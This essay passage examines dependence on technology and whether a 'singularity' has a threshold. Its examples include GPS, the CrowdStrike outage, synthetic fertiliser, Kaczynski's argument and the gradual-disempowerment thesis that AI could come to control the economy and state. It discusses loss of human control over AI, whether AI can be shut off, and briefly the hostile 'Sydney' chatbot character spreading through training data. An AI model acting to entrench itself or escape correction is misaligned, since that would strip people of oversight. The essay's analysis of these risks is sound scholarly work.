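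Winner borrowed the medical term "apraxia", an inability to make coordinated movements, to describe what happens when one important link fails and the whole system stops. His examples were the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast and the 1973 energy crisis. He credited the economist Thorstein Veblen with the underlying argument that the more closely the parts of an industrial system fit together, the less disturbance it can tolerate.

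Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People normally pick a tool to suit a purpose, but in reverse adaptation the tool comes first and they adjust the purpose to fit it. Someone who wants to get around comes to want a car, and then the motorways and fuel supplies that cars require. After the Moon landings, NASA looked for new missions, and Winner thought the underlying argument for them was always that the country should not break up such a capable team. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

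Winner writes as though such systems had intentions, although he also says that people think and decide at every step. Ordinary interests explain his examples well enough. Engineers want to keep their jobs, and cities want to keep their aircraft factories. His evidence shows that large organisations are good at creating demand for what they already do, which is a weaker claim than the title of his book, *Autonomous Technology*, suggests.

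Reverse adaptation makes dependence harder to measure, because a technology can create part of the need that it meets. Nobody in 1900 suffered from the lack of a smartphone, but someone without one today may struggle to use a bank account or board a train. Winner did not call such needs false, because people really have them. But a large loss when a technology is taken away doesn't prove that it made people better off by the same amount.

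He also proposed a way to find out what people depend on, which he called epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who smashed machines. Groups would agree to give up a car, a television or a telephone for a time, without destroying it. They would record their discomfort as data, much as a doctor might observe a patient who has stopped taking a drug.

The method works for individuals but is hard to extend to a society. A volunteer who gives up her telephone can still borrow a neighbour's, and the shops she visits still use theirs. Nobody could responsibly cut off a whole country's electricity as an experiment, so researchers have to use accidents and estimates.

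### Measuring dependence by withdrawal

The withdrawal measure asks what people would lose if a technology stopped, how fast the loss would grow, and how long they would need to replace it. If L(t) is the loss on day t after the technology stops, and a replacement is working after T days, the total loss is

D = L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T).

The cost of losing a technology for one day can be a bad guide to the cost of losing it for longer. Suppose losing one technology costs £100 million every day, while losing another costs £10 million on the first day and the daily cost then doubles each day. Over three days, losing the first technology costs £300 million and losing the second costs £70 million. Over ten days, losing the first costs £1 billion and losing the second costs more than £10 billion.

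Stocks and spares affect L(t). A hospital with a generator loses little in the first hours of a power cut, then a great deal when the fuel runs out. L(t) also depends on whether people had warning and whether the alternatives fail at the same time. A figure for dependence therefore means little without a description of the withdrawal.

Money is also a poor unit for some losses, so it helps to distinguish several kinds of dependence.

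| Kind | What happens on withdrawal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | People do the job another way at little cost | A dishwasher |
| Costly reliance | People carry on, but with heavy losses until the service returns | Satellite navigation |
| Lock-in | An equally good alternative exists, but moving to it is expensive | The width of a railway's tracks |
| Obligate dependence | People cannot survive or function | A ventilator, for a patient who cannot breathe |

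Lock-in is easily confused with obligate dependence. A country locked into one railway track width could change to another and end up no worse off, since trains run equally well on several widths. It keeps the old width because it would have to replace the tracks and the trains together. With obligate dependence, there is no alternative, or none that could be ready in time.

### Satellite navigation

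The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites that broadcast precise time signals. A receiver works out its position from how long the signals take to arrive. Phone networks also use the signals to synchronise their equipment.

O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* what Americans would lose if GPS failed. Their study for the US government combined interviews with nearly 200 experts, surveys of surveyors and smartphone users, and economic models. They estimated that a 30-day outage would cost about $1 billion a day, or about 2% of American daily output in 2017, which was roughly $53 billion.

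The cost of a GPS outage depends heavily on when it happens. According to NIST, the government institute that commissioned the study, an outage of several weeks during the planting season in April and May could cost up to 50% more. Many farmers now use GPS to guide planting, and a missed planting season cannot be made up later. At sea, the worst months would be June to September, and ExecutiveGov's *US Would See $1B in Economic Losses During GPS Outage* (2019) puts maritime losses at around $10 billion.

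O'Connor and colleagues also estimated that GPS had produced $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, and Trajectory Magazine's *A Vulnerable GPS* says about 90% of this came after 2010. The average benefit between 2010 and 2017 was therefore roughly $430 million a day, less than half the daily cost of an outage. The benefits were rising, so the gap was probably smaller by the end of the period.

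Even so, the result is in the direction that Butler's argument about steam would predict. The researchers measured the benefit against technologies that people could have used instead, but those alternatives would not be ready in a sudden outage. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* notes that the damage would depend on how quickly industries could go back to older methods.

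British figures show a much wider gap. In 2017, the consultancy London Economics estimated for the British government that satellite navigation brought benefits of £6.7 billion a year, and that losing it for five days would cost £5.2 billion, more than three quarters of the annual benefit.

These estimates are rough. The British one is about £1 billion a day, or nearly a fifth of the country's daily output, compared with 2% in the American study. Britain is unlikely to be nine times as dependent as the United States. The British study included many losses that do not count as output, such as drivers' time in traffic, and considered a shorter outage, which would give people less time to adapt. Its 2023 update estimated the loss at £1.4 billion for one day and £7.6 billion for seven. The later days would therefore cost less on average than the first, which is what one would expect if people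 began to adapt.

Both studies describe a reliance on satellites that would be expensive to give up. Without satellites, ships and lorries would arrive late and some farmers would lose income, but people sailed, drove and farmed without them within living memory.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to a program that detects attacks on Windows computers. The program tried to read 21 pieces of data when it had received only 20, so it read a part of the computer's memory that it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted.

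Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. But large organisations are CrowdStrike's main customers, so the failure reached airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world on the same morning. Parametrix, a company that analyses such risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

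CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Recovery took much longer, because technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand and delete the faulty file from each. The company said that about 97% of the affected computers were running again by 25 July.

Users affected by the same fault recovered at very different speeds. Most American airlines were close to normal within a few days, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Its system for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes. How an organisation arranges its work therefore partly determines how much it depends on a piece of software.

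The failure's $5.4 billion cost reflects how much companies depend on the computers that CrowdStrike's program was able to stop, rather than on the program itself. Had the program vanished that morning, the computers would have kept working, though with less protection. A small component can do great damage without being something people need. This is a weakness in Winner's talk of important links, because the link that brings a system down may be important only because of its position.

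Amazon's cloud service failed for about 15 hours on 20 October 2025. Amazon's engineers could repair it centrally, but most of the businesses that rented its computers could only wait.

### Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but in a form that plants cannot use, and before the twentieth century farmers relied on manure, on beans and clover, whose roots host bacteria that convert it, and on mined deposits. In 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air:

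N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃.

The reaction requires high pressure, a temperature of several hundred degrees and a catalyst. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, built the first full-scale plant, which opened in 1913. Factories still use essentially the same process, and most get the hydrogen from natural gas.

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil estimated that around 40% of the people alive at the end of the century depended on this process for their food. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the share at 48% in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008). They calculated that a hectare of farmland fed 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 a century later, and attributed the increase mainly to synthetic nitrogen. Applied to today's population of about 8.3 billion, the two estimated shares give 3.3 to 4 billion people.

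That is not a forecast of deaths, because people could waste less food, return more manure to the fields, and eat less meat, which would free the grain now fed to animals. With decades of preparation, these changes might replace much of the fertiliser, but after a sudden loss they would come too late for a very large number of people.

The effects of losing fertiliser would appear slowly. Shops would look normal for weeks, and the world usually stores enough grain for a few months. The serious damage would come with the next harvests, so a government that judged the danger by the first month would wrongly conclude that fertiliser matters less than satellite navigation.

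In April 2021, Sri Lanka's government carried out something close to Winner's experiment, though not for his reasons, when it banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. Rice production reportedly fell by about a fifth within six months, and the government lifted most of the ban in November. The case doesn't isolate the effect of losing fertiliser, because farmers lost pesticides as well. It also understates the effect of a worldwide ban, because Sri Lanka could still buy rice abroad.

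Humanity would survive the loss of synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, as Forster's surface dwellers survived the collapse of the Machine, but several billion people need the fertilizer to stay alive. This dependence developed as Butler described, through growth in the population that the technology feeds.

### Dependence without a runaway, and a runaway without dependence

Almost nothing else about fertiliser resembles a singularity. Ammonia plants have no intelligence and do not design better plants. Engineers have made all the improvements since 1913. Fertiliser helped sustain twentieth-century population growth, but nobody has identified a separate break in world output that began with it. Agronomists can predict quite accurately how a field will respond to more or less fertiliser.

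People haven't lost their understanding of it either. The chemistry is in school textbooks, and companies in dozens of countries know how to build the plants. Forster's story can mislead here, because people can depend almost totally on something they understand completely. Ignorance does make dependence more dangerous, because repairs take longer.

People can also keep full technical control of a technology they depend on. Governments could close every ammonia plant in the world within days. Butler's treatise illustrates this kind of control with an engine driver who can stop the train whenever he pleases, although other people and circumstances determine when he can choose to. The same qualification applies to Marcus's remark that people could still shut AI off.

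A runaway process can also exist without anyone depending on it. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting atom caused, on average, very slightly more than one further atom to split, so the power doubled about every two minutes. With an average below one, the reaction would have died away, so this is a sharp threshold like the one at r = 1. Fermi let the power reach about half a watt and then shut the reaction down, which disrupted nobody because nobody was using the power.

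The chain reaction was a runaway process but not an intelligence explosion, because it did not improve its own design. An AI company could produce a closer parallel. Suppose its research loop rose above the threshold inside one data centre, using an unreleased model. This would meet the feedback test and might soon meet the capability test. If the company switched the system off that week, it would lose its investment, but hospital operations and harvests would go ahead as normal.

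Companies sell their models early, partly to pay for the next ones, so use outside the laboratory will probably grow alongside capability. But sales are a poor measure of dependence. A firm that spends heavily on a model still depends little on it if it can return to last year's software in an afternoon. If the firm has dismissed the staff who knew the old methods, however, it may need years to replace them.

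## Can gradual dependence reach a point of no return?

A firm that loses its skilled staff can usually train new ones eventually. If a whole society could no longer replace its lost skills, it would have passed a point of no return, after which nobody could prevent or reverse the outcome, whether or not anyone had noticed. Several writers have argued that people could pass such a point by relying on technology for ordinary convenience, without any machine rebelling.

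### Kaczynski's argument

The most discussed version is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician and terrorist whom newspapers called the Unabomber. His bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recounts finding the passage in a book by Kurzweil, where readers learn who wrote it only when they turn the page. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". The reasoning has four premises:

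1. Computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Society becomes so complex that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running.
4. People come to depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

Therefore, the machines end up in effective control, although people never chose to hand over power and the machines never seized it.

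The argument's strength is that it does not require anyone to make a mistake. Each decision to delegate can be sensible, yet together they can lead to a situation nobody would have chosen. Joy made a similar point about new technologies in general, arguing that small, individually sensible advances add up to great power and great danger.

The premise about complexity is weaker because people can govern a system without making each of its decisions, as they do when they set price limits on automated markets.

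Like Butler, Kaczynski moves too quickly from needing machines to being under their control. He could reply that people who don't understand a machine's decisions can't direct it sensibly. But they may still be able to judge the results, as an airline passenger who can't fly knows whether the plane has landed in the right city. They could then replace a system that serves them badly with a better one. Kaczynski's conclusion therefore follows only if dependent people have also lost the ability to tell good results from bad, or have no other system to turn to.

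Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He expected a tiny elite to run the large systems, while everyone else, no longer needed for work, lived at the elite's mercy. In that case, most people could reach a point of no return even if the elite did not.

Joy showed the passage to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer. Hillis, responding mainly to Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may well be right, but people can get used to a change that they are unable to undo.

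### How slow pressure can cause a lasting jump

A simple equation shows how a gradual cause can have a sudden effect that is hard to reverse:

dx/dt = a + x − x³.

Here x measures how much of a task machines do. At about −1 people do nearly all of it, at 0 people and machines share it equally, and at about 1 machines do nearly all of it. The variable a is the pressure to delegate the task to machines, which might come from lower costs or faster results. When a is negative, the pressure is to give the task back to people.

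The x term represents self-reinforcement. Once machines do most of a task, people lose practice and firms redesign the work around the machines, so machines take over more of it. The same term also keeps people doing tasks they already mostly do themselves, since they stay skilled at them. The −x³ term keeps x from growing without limit.

The task stops shifting when dx/dt is zero. With no pressure in either direction, this happens at −1, 0 and 1. The state at 0 is unstable, because the slightest push sends x away from it. The other two are stable, so a task run by either people or machines stays that way.

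As the pressure a slowly rises, the stable human-run state shifts a little at first. When a passes 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, that state disappears and x climbs to the machine-run state.

| Pressure to delegate (a) | Where x settles if people have been running the task | Where x settles if machines have been running it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
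| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Raising the pressure, a, from 0 to 0.38 moves x by only 0.37, but raising it another 0.01 moves x by 1.79. Returning a to 0 doesn't restore the human-run state, because x settles at 1. To restore that state, a has to fall below about −0.385. Scientists call this failure to return hysteresis.

The task also becomes more vulnerable to shocks as the pressure rises. With no pressure, a shock would have to move x from −1 past 0 to tip the task over to machines. At a pressure of 0.38, the stable and unstable states are closer together, with the unstable state at −0.52, and a shock of about 0.11 is enough. A strike that forced an employer to rely on machines for a month might make no lasting difference when the pressure is low, but could tip the task over when it is high. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*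 (2025) describes gradual loss of control similarly, as an accumulation of lesser disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

People living through the change might not notice it. If the pressure rises from 0.38 to 0.39 and stays there, x takes about 25 units of time to rise from −0.63 to 0, then only about two more to reach 1.1. Bringing the pressure back to 0.38 returns the task to people only if they do it before x passes −0.52, when x is still barely moving. They would have longer if they could remove the pressure altogether, because x would then fall back from anywhere below 0. The point of no return therefore depends partly on how strongly people can respond.

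This equation is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real task. The jump comes from the assumption that delegation reinforces itself. Without that reinforcement, as in dx/dt = a − x, x would follow the pressure up and back down.

There is some reason to think the assumption holds in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and workers who expect machines to take over a task stop investing in the skills it needs. This makes the takeover more likely.

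But some firms go back to employing people. Marcus describes a "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of cutting staff with AI and later quietly rehire people. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which some executives blame the reversal on AI's costs and limitations. These firms could rehire because people with the right skills were still looking for work. Rehiring would be much harder if a generation had never learned the job.

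### A parallel from biology

Biologists know of cases where dependence became permanent. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described "major transitions" in the history of life. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that after such a transition, organisms or other units that could once reproduce alone can do so only as part of a larger unit. Mitochondria, which supply human cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that joined another microbe. They have since lost most of their genes and cannot live outside a cell.

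It isn't obvious when such a transition begins. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* summarises the view of the biologist Jacobus Boomsma that it begins when formerly independent units become irreversibly committed to their role. In some insect colonies, for example, a worker's body is suited only to being a worker. On this view, long periods of cooperation can come before the threshold and long periods of refinement can follow it.

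In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that people and AI could go through a transition of this kind. Natural selection requires things that vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Rainey thinks outside circumstances can impose these properties on a group before its members have evolved to work together.

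He supports this with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which were identical except for a fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used each to start two new ones. In a comparison set, they picked the survivors at random. After 35 rounds, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community in the random set. The selected communities were still mixed because selection between communities had overridden competition within them.

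Rainey then imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. The pairs of person and device would vary and pass on their characteristics, so natural selection could act on each pair as a unit. At first people could manage without their devices, but selection could favour pairs whose members depended more on each other, until the law was no longer needed to keep them together.

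One objection is that people have used hammers for a very long time without forming a new kind of organism with them. Rainey accepts that people and hammers also shape each other, but replies that mutual dependence could develop much faster with AI because it can learn from its user and respond immediately.

That reply doesn't solve the problem that humans reproduce slowly. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations take about 900 years. AI systems go out of date within a year or two, and a child might replace an inherited one. Rainey calls the transition "imminently realizable", but that seems true only of the law that would start it.

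Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes several routes to a new evolutionary individual. In the route most like present AI, a model that serves millions of people might influence who has children and how they live, but no new individual forms because the model and its users do not reproduce together. Rainey also suggests a quicker route through business. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy it to a new site and recruit new staff there, so successful firms would leave descendants resembling themselves. But employees would still have children without the firm's help and could leave for another job.

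Other biologists doubt that the framework suits human beings at all. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, points out that lower-level units lose internal parts when they merge into a larger individual, and finds little sign of this in people. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* accepts that people increasingly cannot manage without society, but notes that this does not make society reproduce. Both objections concern human societies, but the same reasoning applies to people and their machines. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the collection containing Rainey's first paper, calls the whole field still "largely speculative".

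These objections are convincing against the claim that a human transition is under way. They do not rule out irreversible dependence, since people could become unable to live without AI while remaining separate organisms, just as billions already cannot live without synthetic fertiliser. Rainey's most useful warning is that whoever starts a partnership may not end up controlling it. He thinks people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

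### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues give a similar warning based on economics and politics. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not function without people. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

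In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms have a reason to produce those things. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and their influence as customers, unless they owned capital or governments supported them.

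The economy might still grow. In a milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people become richer while AI systems direct a growing share of spending. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Nordhaus's test of whether capital's share of income is growing would help detect either outcome, but it wouldn't show who was making the decisions.

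Culture has depended on people in a different way, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create, choose and pass on ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later models' training text, and even models from other companies could easily adopt the same character. The harm was small, and the case also shows that people can stop such an idea, since AI companies now usually train their models to avoid the character.

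States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as police and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that worry, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. The paper compares such a state with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments are often less responsive to their citizens.

The comparison has limits in both directions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a government doesn't automatically abandon its citizens when it gets another source of income. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has yet had a government that needs its people for none of these things, so we don't know how such a government would treat them.

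Kulveit and colleagues think the effects would reinforce one another. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government supports them with taxes on AI profits. Citizens would still have an income, but they would depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to protect the arrangement. All of this could happen even if no AI system wanted power and each did exactly what its owner asked.

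The argument depends largely on how completely AI can replace people. If some essential part of the work still required people, employers would have to pay them and governments would have to keep them willing to do it. So although the argument describes gradual change, it still relies on AI eventually doing nearly everything at least as well as people, which is close to the capability test.

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but they list the location of any tipping points as an open research question. They give no probability or date of their own, though they quote a personal estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040.

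### Would people push back?

One objection is that people would notice they were losing influence and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies gaining influence could use it to shape opinion and policy, and that countries that held back would fall behind others. Another objection is that institutions restrain one another, as when states regulate markets. The researchers reply that institutions' influence on one another can also do harm, and cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and culture.

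The tobacco case also supports the other side. Public health campaigns, taxes and advertising bans eventually worked, though only after decades and many deaths, and smoking among American adults fell from over 40% in the mid-1960s to under 12% in 2022. The replies show only that restraints on AI could fail. Tobacco companies also always needed customers and workers, whereas the paper is about a future in which companies might need neither.

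Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that accounts like this one treat technology as the main cause of events and show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest and political conflict.

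He overstates the second point. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, strikes and protests, and include a section on how institutions might restrain one another, although they are pessimistic about the results. His criticism is stronger as a reason to doubt their forecast. Opposition to AI has already led to the cancellation of American data centre projects, and nobody knows how much it would grow if millions of people lost their jobs.

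The equation for delegation can include this kind of resistance:

dx/dt = a + bx − x³,

where b is the strength of self-reinforcement minus the strength of resistance to it. The human-run state now disappears when a passes 2(b/3)^(3/2). When b is 1, this gives 0.385, as before. When b is 0.5, it gives 0.136, and people can restore the old state by bringing a below −0.136. The task tips earlier, but the change is smaller and much easier to reverse. When b is zero or negative, there is no jump at all, and the task moves gradually back and forth with the pressure. Resistance could therefore prevent a point of no return without stopping delegation, as long as it cancelled the self-reinforcement.

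Jedlička also proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting a technological singularity. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers make a sound bank fail by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Similarly, even false declarations that the singularity has begun might make firms rush to replace workers, or provoke the opposition that Jedlička thinks others have ignored.

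### Crossing without noticing

Bostrom's comparison with a black hole concerns whether people would recognise a point of no return. Nothing can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon. He told Business Insider that someone falling in would glide over the horizon and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever, though to them "everything still seems the same as before" (quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*).

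He is right that people might be unable to turn back even if nothing had obviously changed. A point of no return concerns which futures remain possible, and people can lose a possibility long before they try to use it. In the equation for delegation, too, the chance to turn back can vanish while x is barely moving.

However, nobody can calculate a point of no return for society the way physicists can calculate where an event horizon lies from a black hole's mass and spin, and a society can usually go back given enough money and time. The comparison also provides no evidence that people have crossed such a point. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive whom The Week also quotes, denied that they had, but urged business owners to find out what their AI systems can do unsupervised and what would show that the systems' autonomy was outgrowing their controls.

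Life could feel normal even after a point of no return, so whether people can still stop would be better evidence. Marcus's claim that they can still shut AI off is therefore a relevant reply to Bostrom, but it combines three abilities that people could lose at different times.

Physical ability means someone can stop the machines, for example by cutting their power. Economic ability means people could bear the loss. Political ability means those with the authority to stop the machines would agree to do so and could make others comply. The table's entries for AI are judgements about autumn 2026.

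| Process | Physical ability to stop | Economic ability | Political ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi's chain reaction in 1942 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making synthetic fertiliser | Yes, within days | No, because billions need the food | No |
| Training more powerful AI | Yes | Yes, though investors would lose heavily | Shown only for short pauses by single companies |
| Using existing AI | Mostly, though copies on private computers are harder to reach | Probably, at a heavy cost | Very unlikely |

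Marcus's claim is correct about physical ability, because the most capable models run in large data centres that need a constant supply of electricity. He is probably right about economic ability too, because chatbots based on large language models came into wide use only after 2022, and people produced food and ran hospitals without them before then.

Political ability is the most doubtful. Apart from the greed that Marcus blames, competition would make stopping hard. A company that paused alone would lose customers to its rivals, and a government that imposed a pause might fear falling behind other countries. All might prefer a general pause to a race, but each might keep going because it didn't trust the others to stop.

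This also means that Marcus and Kaczynski don't contradict each other. In Kaczynski's scenario, the switch still works, but people depend too heavily on the machines to use it. Physical ability is likely to be the last of the three that people lose, so still having it is a poor guide to how close they are to a point of no return.

Kaczynski confuses being unable to stop using a technology suddenly with being unable to stop using it at all. Suppose a city's water company can keep supplying water for ten days without its control software, and training staff to run the pumps themselves takes five days. If the software fails, the company can recover. As experienced staff retire, training takes eight days, then eleven, at which point a sudden failure would leave the city without water. But the company could still train people while the software was running and then switch it off.

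Dependence reaches a point of no return only when this planned exit has also become impossible. There might be nobody left who could teach the work, or whoever controlled the software might refuse to allow the change. Competition could have nearly the same effect if no firm could afford spare staff while its rivals did without them.

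## Is the distinction between a threshold and gradual change coherent?

The water company's threshold was exact because it could supply water for only ten days without its software. Most proposed thresholds for the singularity have no such fixed number behind them, and a sceptic may doubt that they are thresholds at all. An ancient puzzle sharpens this doubt. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap either. (*Soros* is Greek for "heap".) Applied to machines, the argument has two premises:

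1. A world in which machines do none of people's tasks has not had a singularity.
2. If a world has not had a singularity, automating one more task does not bring one about.

Therefore, a world in which machines do every task has not had a singularity.

The second premise sounds right, since nobody would say the singularity began when a program learned to file expense claims. But the same reasoning works in reverse. Suppose a world in which machines do everything has had a singularity, and handing one task back to people never undoes it. Then a world in which people do everything by hand has had one too. This reasoning implies both that the singularity can never come and that it was always here, so it must contain a mistake. Philosophers disagree about what the mistake is, and their answers have different consequences for the claim that the singularity has begun.

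### Three theories of vagueness

"Heap" is a vague word, meaning that it has clear cases and borderline cases but no agreed boundary. Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. On their view, there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, and there would be a particular task whose automation brought about the singularity, so the second premise is false.

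Williamson thinks people's use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He explains our ignorance of the boundary with a margin for error. Someone can know that an object is blue only if objects of a very slightly different colour are also blue. This condition fails close to the boundary, so a correct answer there is only a lucky guess.

If epistemicism is right, "the singularity has begun" is either true or false today. If 2026 is a borderline case, either Clark or Marcus is correct, but neither of them knows it. Epistemicism also has the odd consequence that executives who keep announcing the singularity could eventually make their statement true just by changing what the word means, since use fixes its boundary. Most defenders of epistemicism admit that it is hard to believe even for "heap". It is harder to believe for "singularity", because relatively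 few people use the word and they disagree about what it means, so there is little to fix an exact boundary.

Supervaluationists, following a 1975 paper by Kit Fine, think there are several acceptable ways to make a vague word precise. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose economists could reasonably put the threshold for a break in growth anywhere from 10% to 30% a year. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, below every cutoff in that range, so the claim that the break has happened is false, and economists can say so without choosing a cutoff.

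Suppose growth rises steadily from 5% in 2040 to 35% in 2050. In 2050, it would be true that growth had crossed the threshold in some year, but it would not be true of any particular year. Critics find this strange, since a statement about "some year" is normally true only if it is true of a particular year. The range of acceptable cutoffs is also vague, because nobody can say exactly why 10% is acceptable and 9% isn't.

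Degree theorists, such as Joseph Goguen and Lotfi Zadeh, let truth vary from 0 to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and automating each one adds 0.001 to the truth of "the singularity has happened". Under a standard rule, an "if" sentence falls short of full truth only by the amount that its second half is less true than its first. Each step of the argument is therefore true to degree 0.999. This explains why each step is so convincing, even though the losses add up over 1,000 steps and make the conclusion completely false.

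Degree theory fits Altman's remark that the singularity happens bit by bit, since the claim that the singularity has begun could be partly true. But the theory requires someone to assign numbers to degrees of truth, and there may be no single scale for them. The encyclopedia gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where perhaps neither is redder than the other. Similarly, it isn't clear whether an economy that grows by 15% a year with mediocre machines is closer to a singularity than an ordinary economy with one superhuman machine locked in a laboratory.

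None of the three theories supports the sceptic's conclusion, but they don't give much support to Stripe's date of 1 January 2026 either. Under all three, the date could be a convention or a lucky guess, but not something the company had discovered.

### One more task can make a difference

The puzzle also needs a scale on which neighbouring cases hardly differ. Counting grains of wheat provides such a scale, but counting automated tasks may not. A research project might have 100 steps that take people equally long and have to happen in order, with machines that complete any step they can do almost instantly. Automating a 51st step would cut the human time from 50 steps to 49, a saving of 2%. Automating a 99th would cut it from two steps to one, which would double the speed of the project. Automating the last one would remove the wait for people.

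The second premise is therefore plausible as a description of how people use a word, but it can be false about what automation does. It can also be false for a research loop that is close to sustaining itself, because a small improvement could push the loop's strength past the critical value.

### Sudden or slow, in kind or in degree

Two things can be different even if the boundary between them is blurred. The Latin spoken in Roman Gaul turned into French over many centuries. Parents could always talk to their children, and no generation switched from one language to the other, but someone who knows only modern French can't read Cicero.

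This example also shows that a difference in kind need not be sudden. A workable test for such a difference is whether the rules and methods people used before a change still work after it. A Latin grammar, for example, is of little use for parsing French. The test is vague too, since rules can partly fail, but it separates clear cases and does not depend on how fast the change happened.

| | Difference in kind | Difference in degree |
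|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The first nuclear explosion, in July 1945 | The fall in share prices on 6 May 2010 |
| Slow | The Industrial Revolution | The rise in average height over the past century |

After 1945, having a larger army than its enemy no longer guaranteed a country's safety. The Flash Crash took minutes and frightened many people, but shares traded under the same rules that evening as they had that morning.

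When a difference in kind arrives slowly, crossing the threshold takes a period of time with no clear start or end. Altman's smooth curve therefore rules out an exact moment when humanity passed an event horizon, but not a singularity, because gradual change can still produce a very different world.

This also weakens the rival account, which sees only growing dependence on technology. Its supporters would have to show that the rules by which people work, govern and make forecasts will continue to apply. They often point out that the change has been gradual, but this shows only that it was slow.

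How sudden a change looks also depends on the timescale. The Industrial Revolution would look like a sudden jump on a chart with one point every thousand years. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) counts both a takeoff of a few hours and a transition lasting decades as singularities. He also describes the view of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but denies that there will be a discontinuity. Chaisson sees no reason to think that, on a cosmic scale, this step is more important than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. He may be right, but people living through the step have good reason to use a shorter timescale.

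Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, also identify the choice of time frame as one of three non-technical questions that divide experts on whether AI will transform society. Some disputes about a threshold would therefore continue even if both sides agreed on what AI can do.

### Boiling is less sharp than it looks

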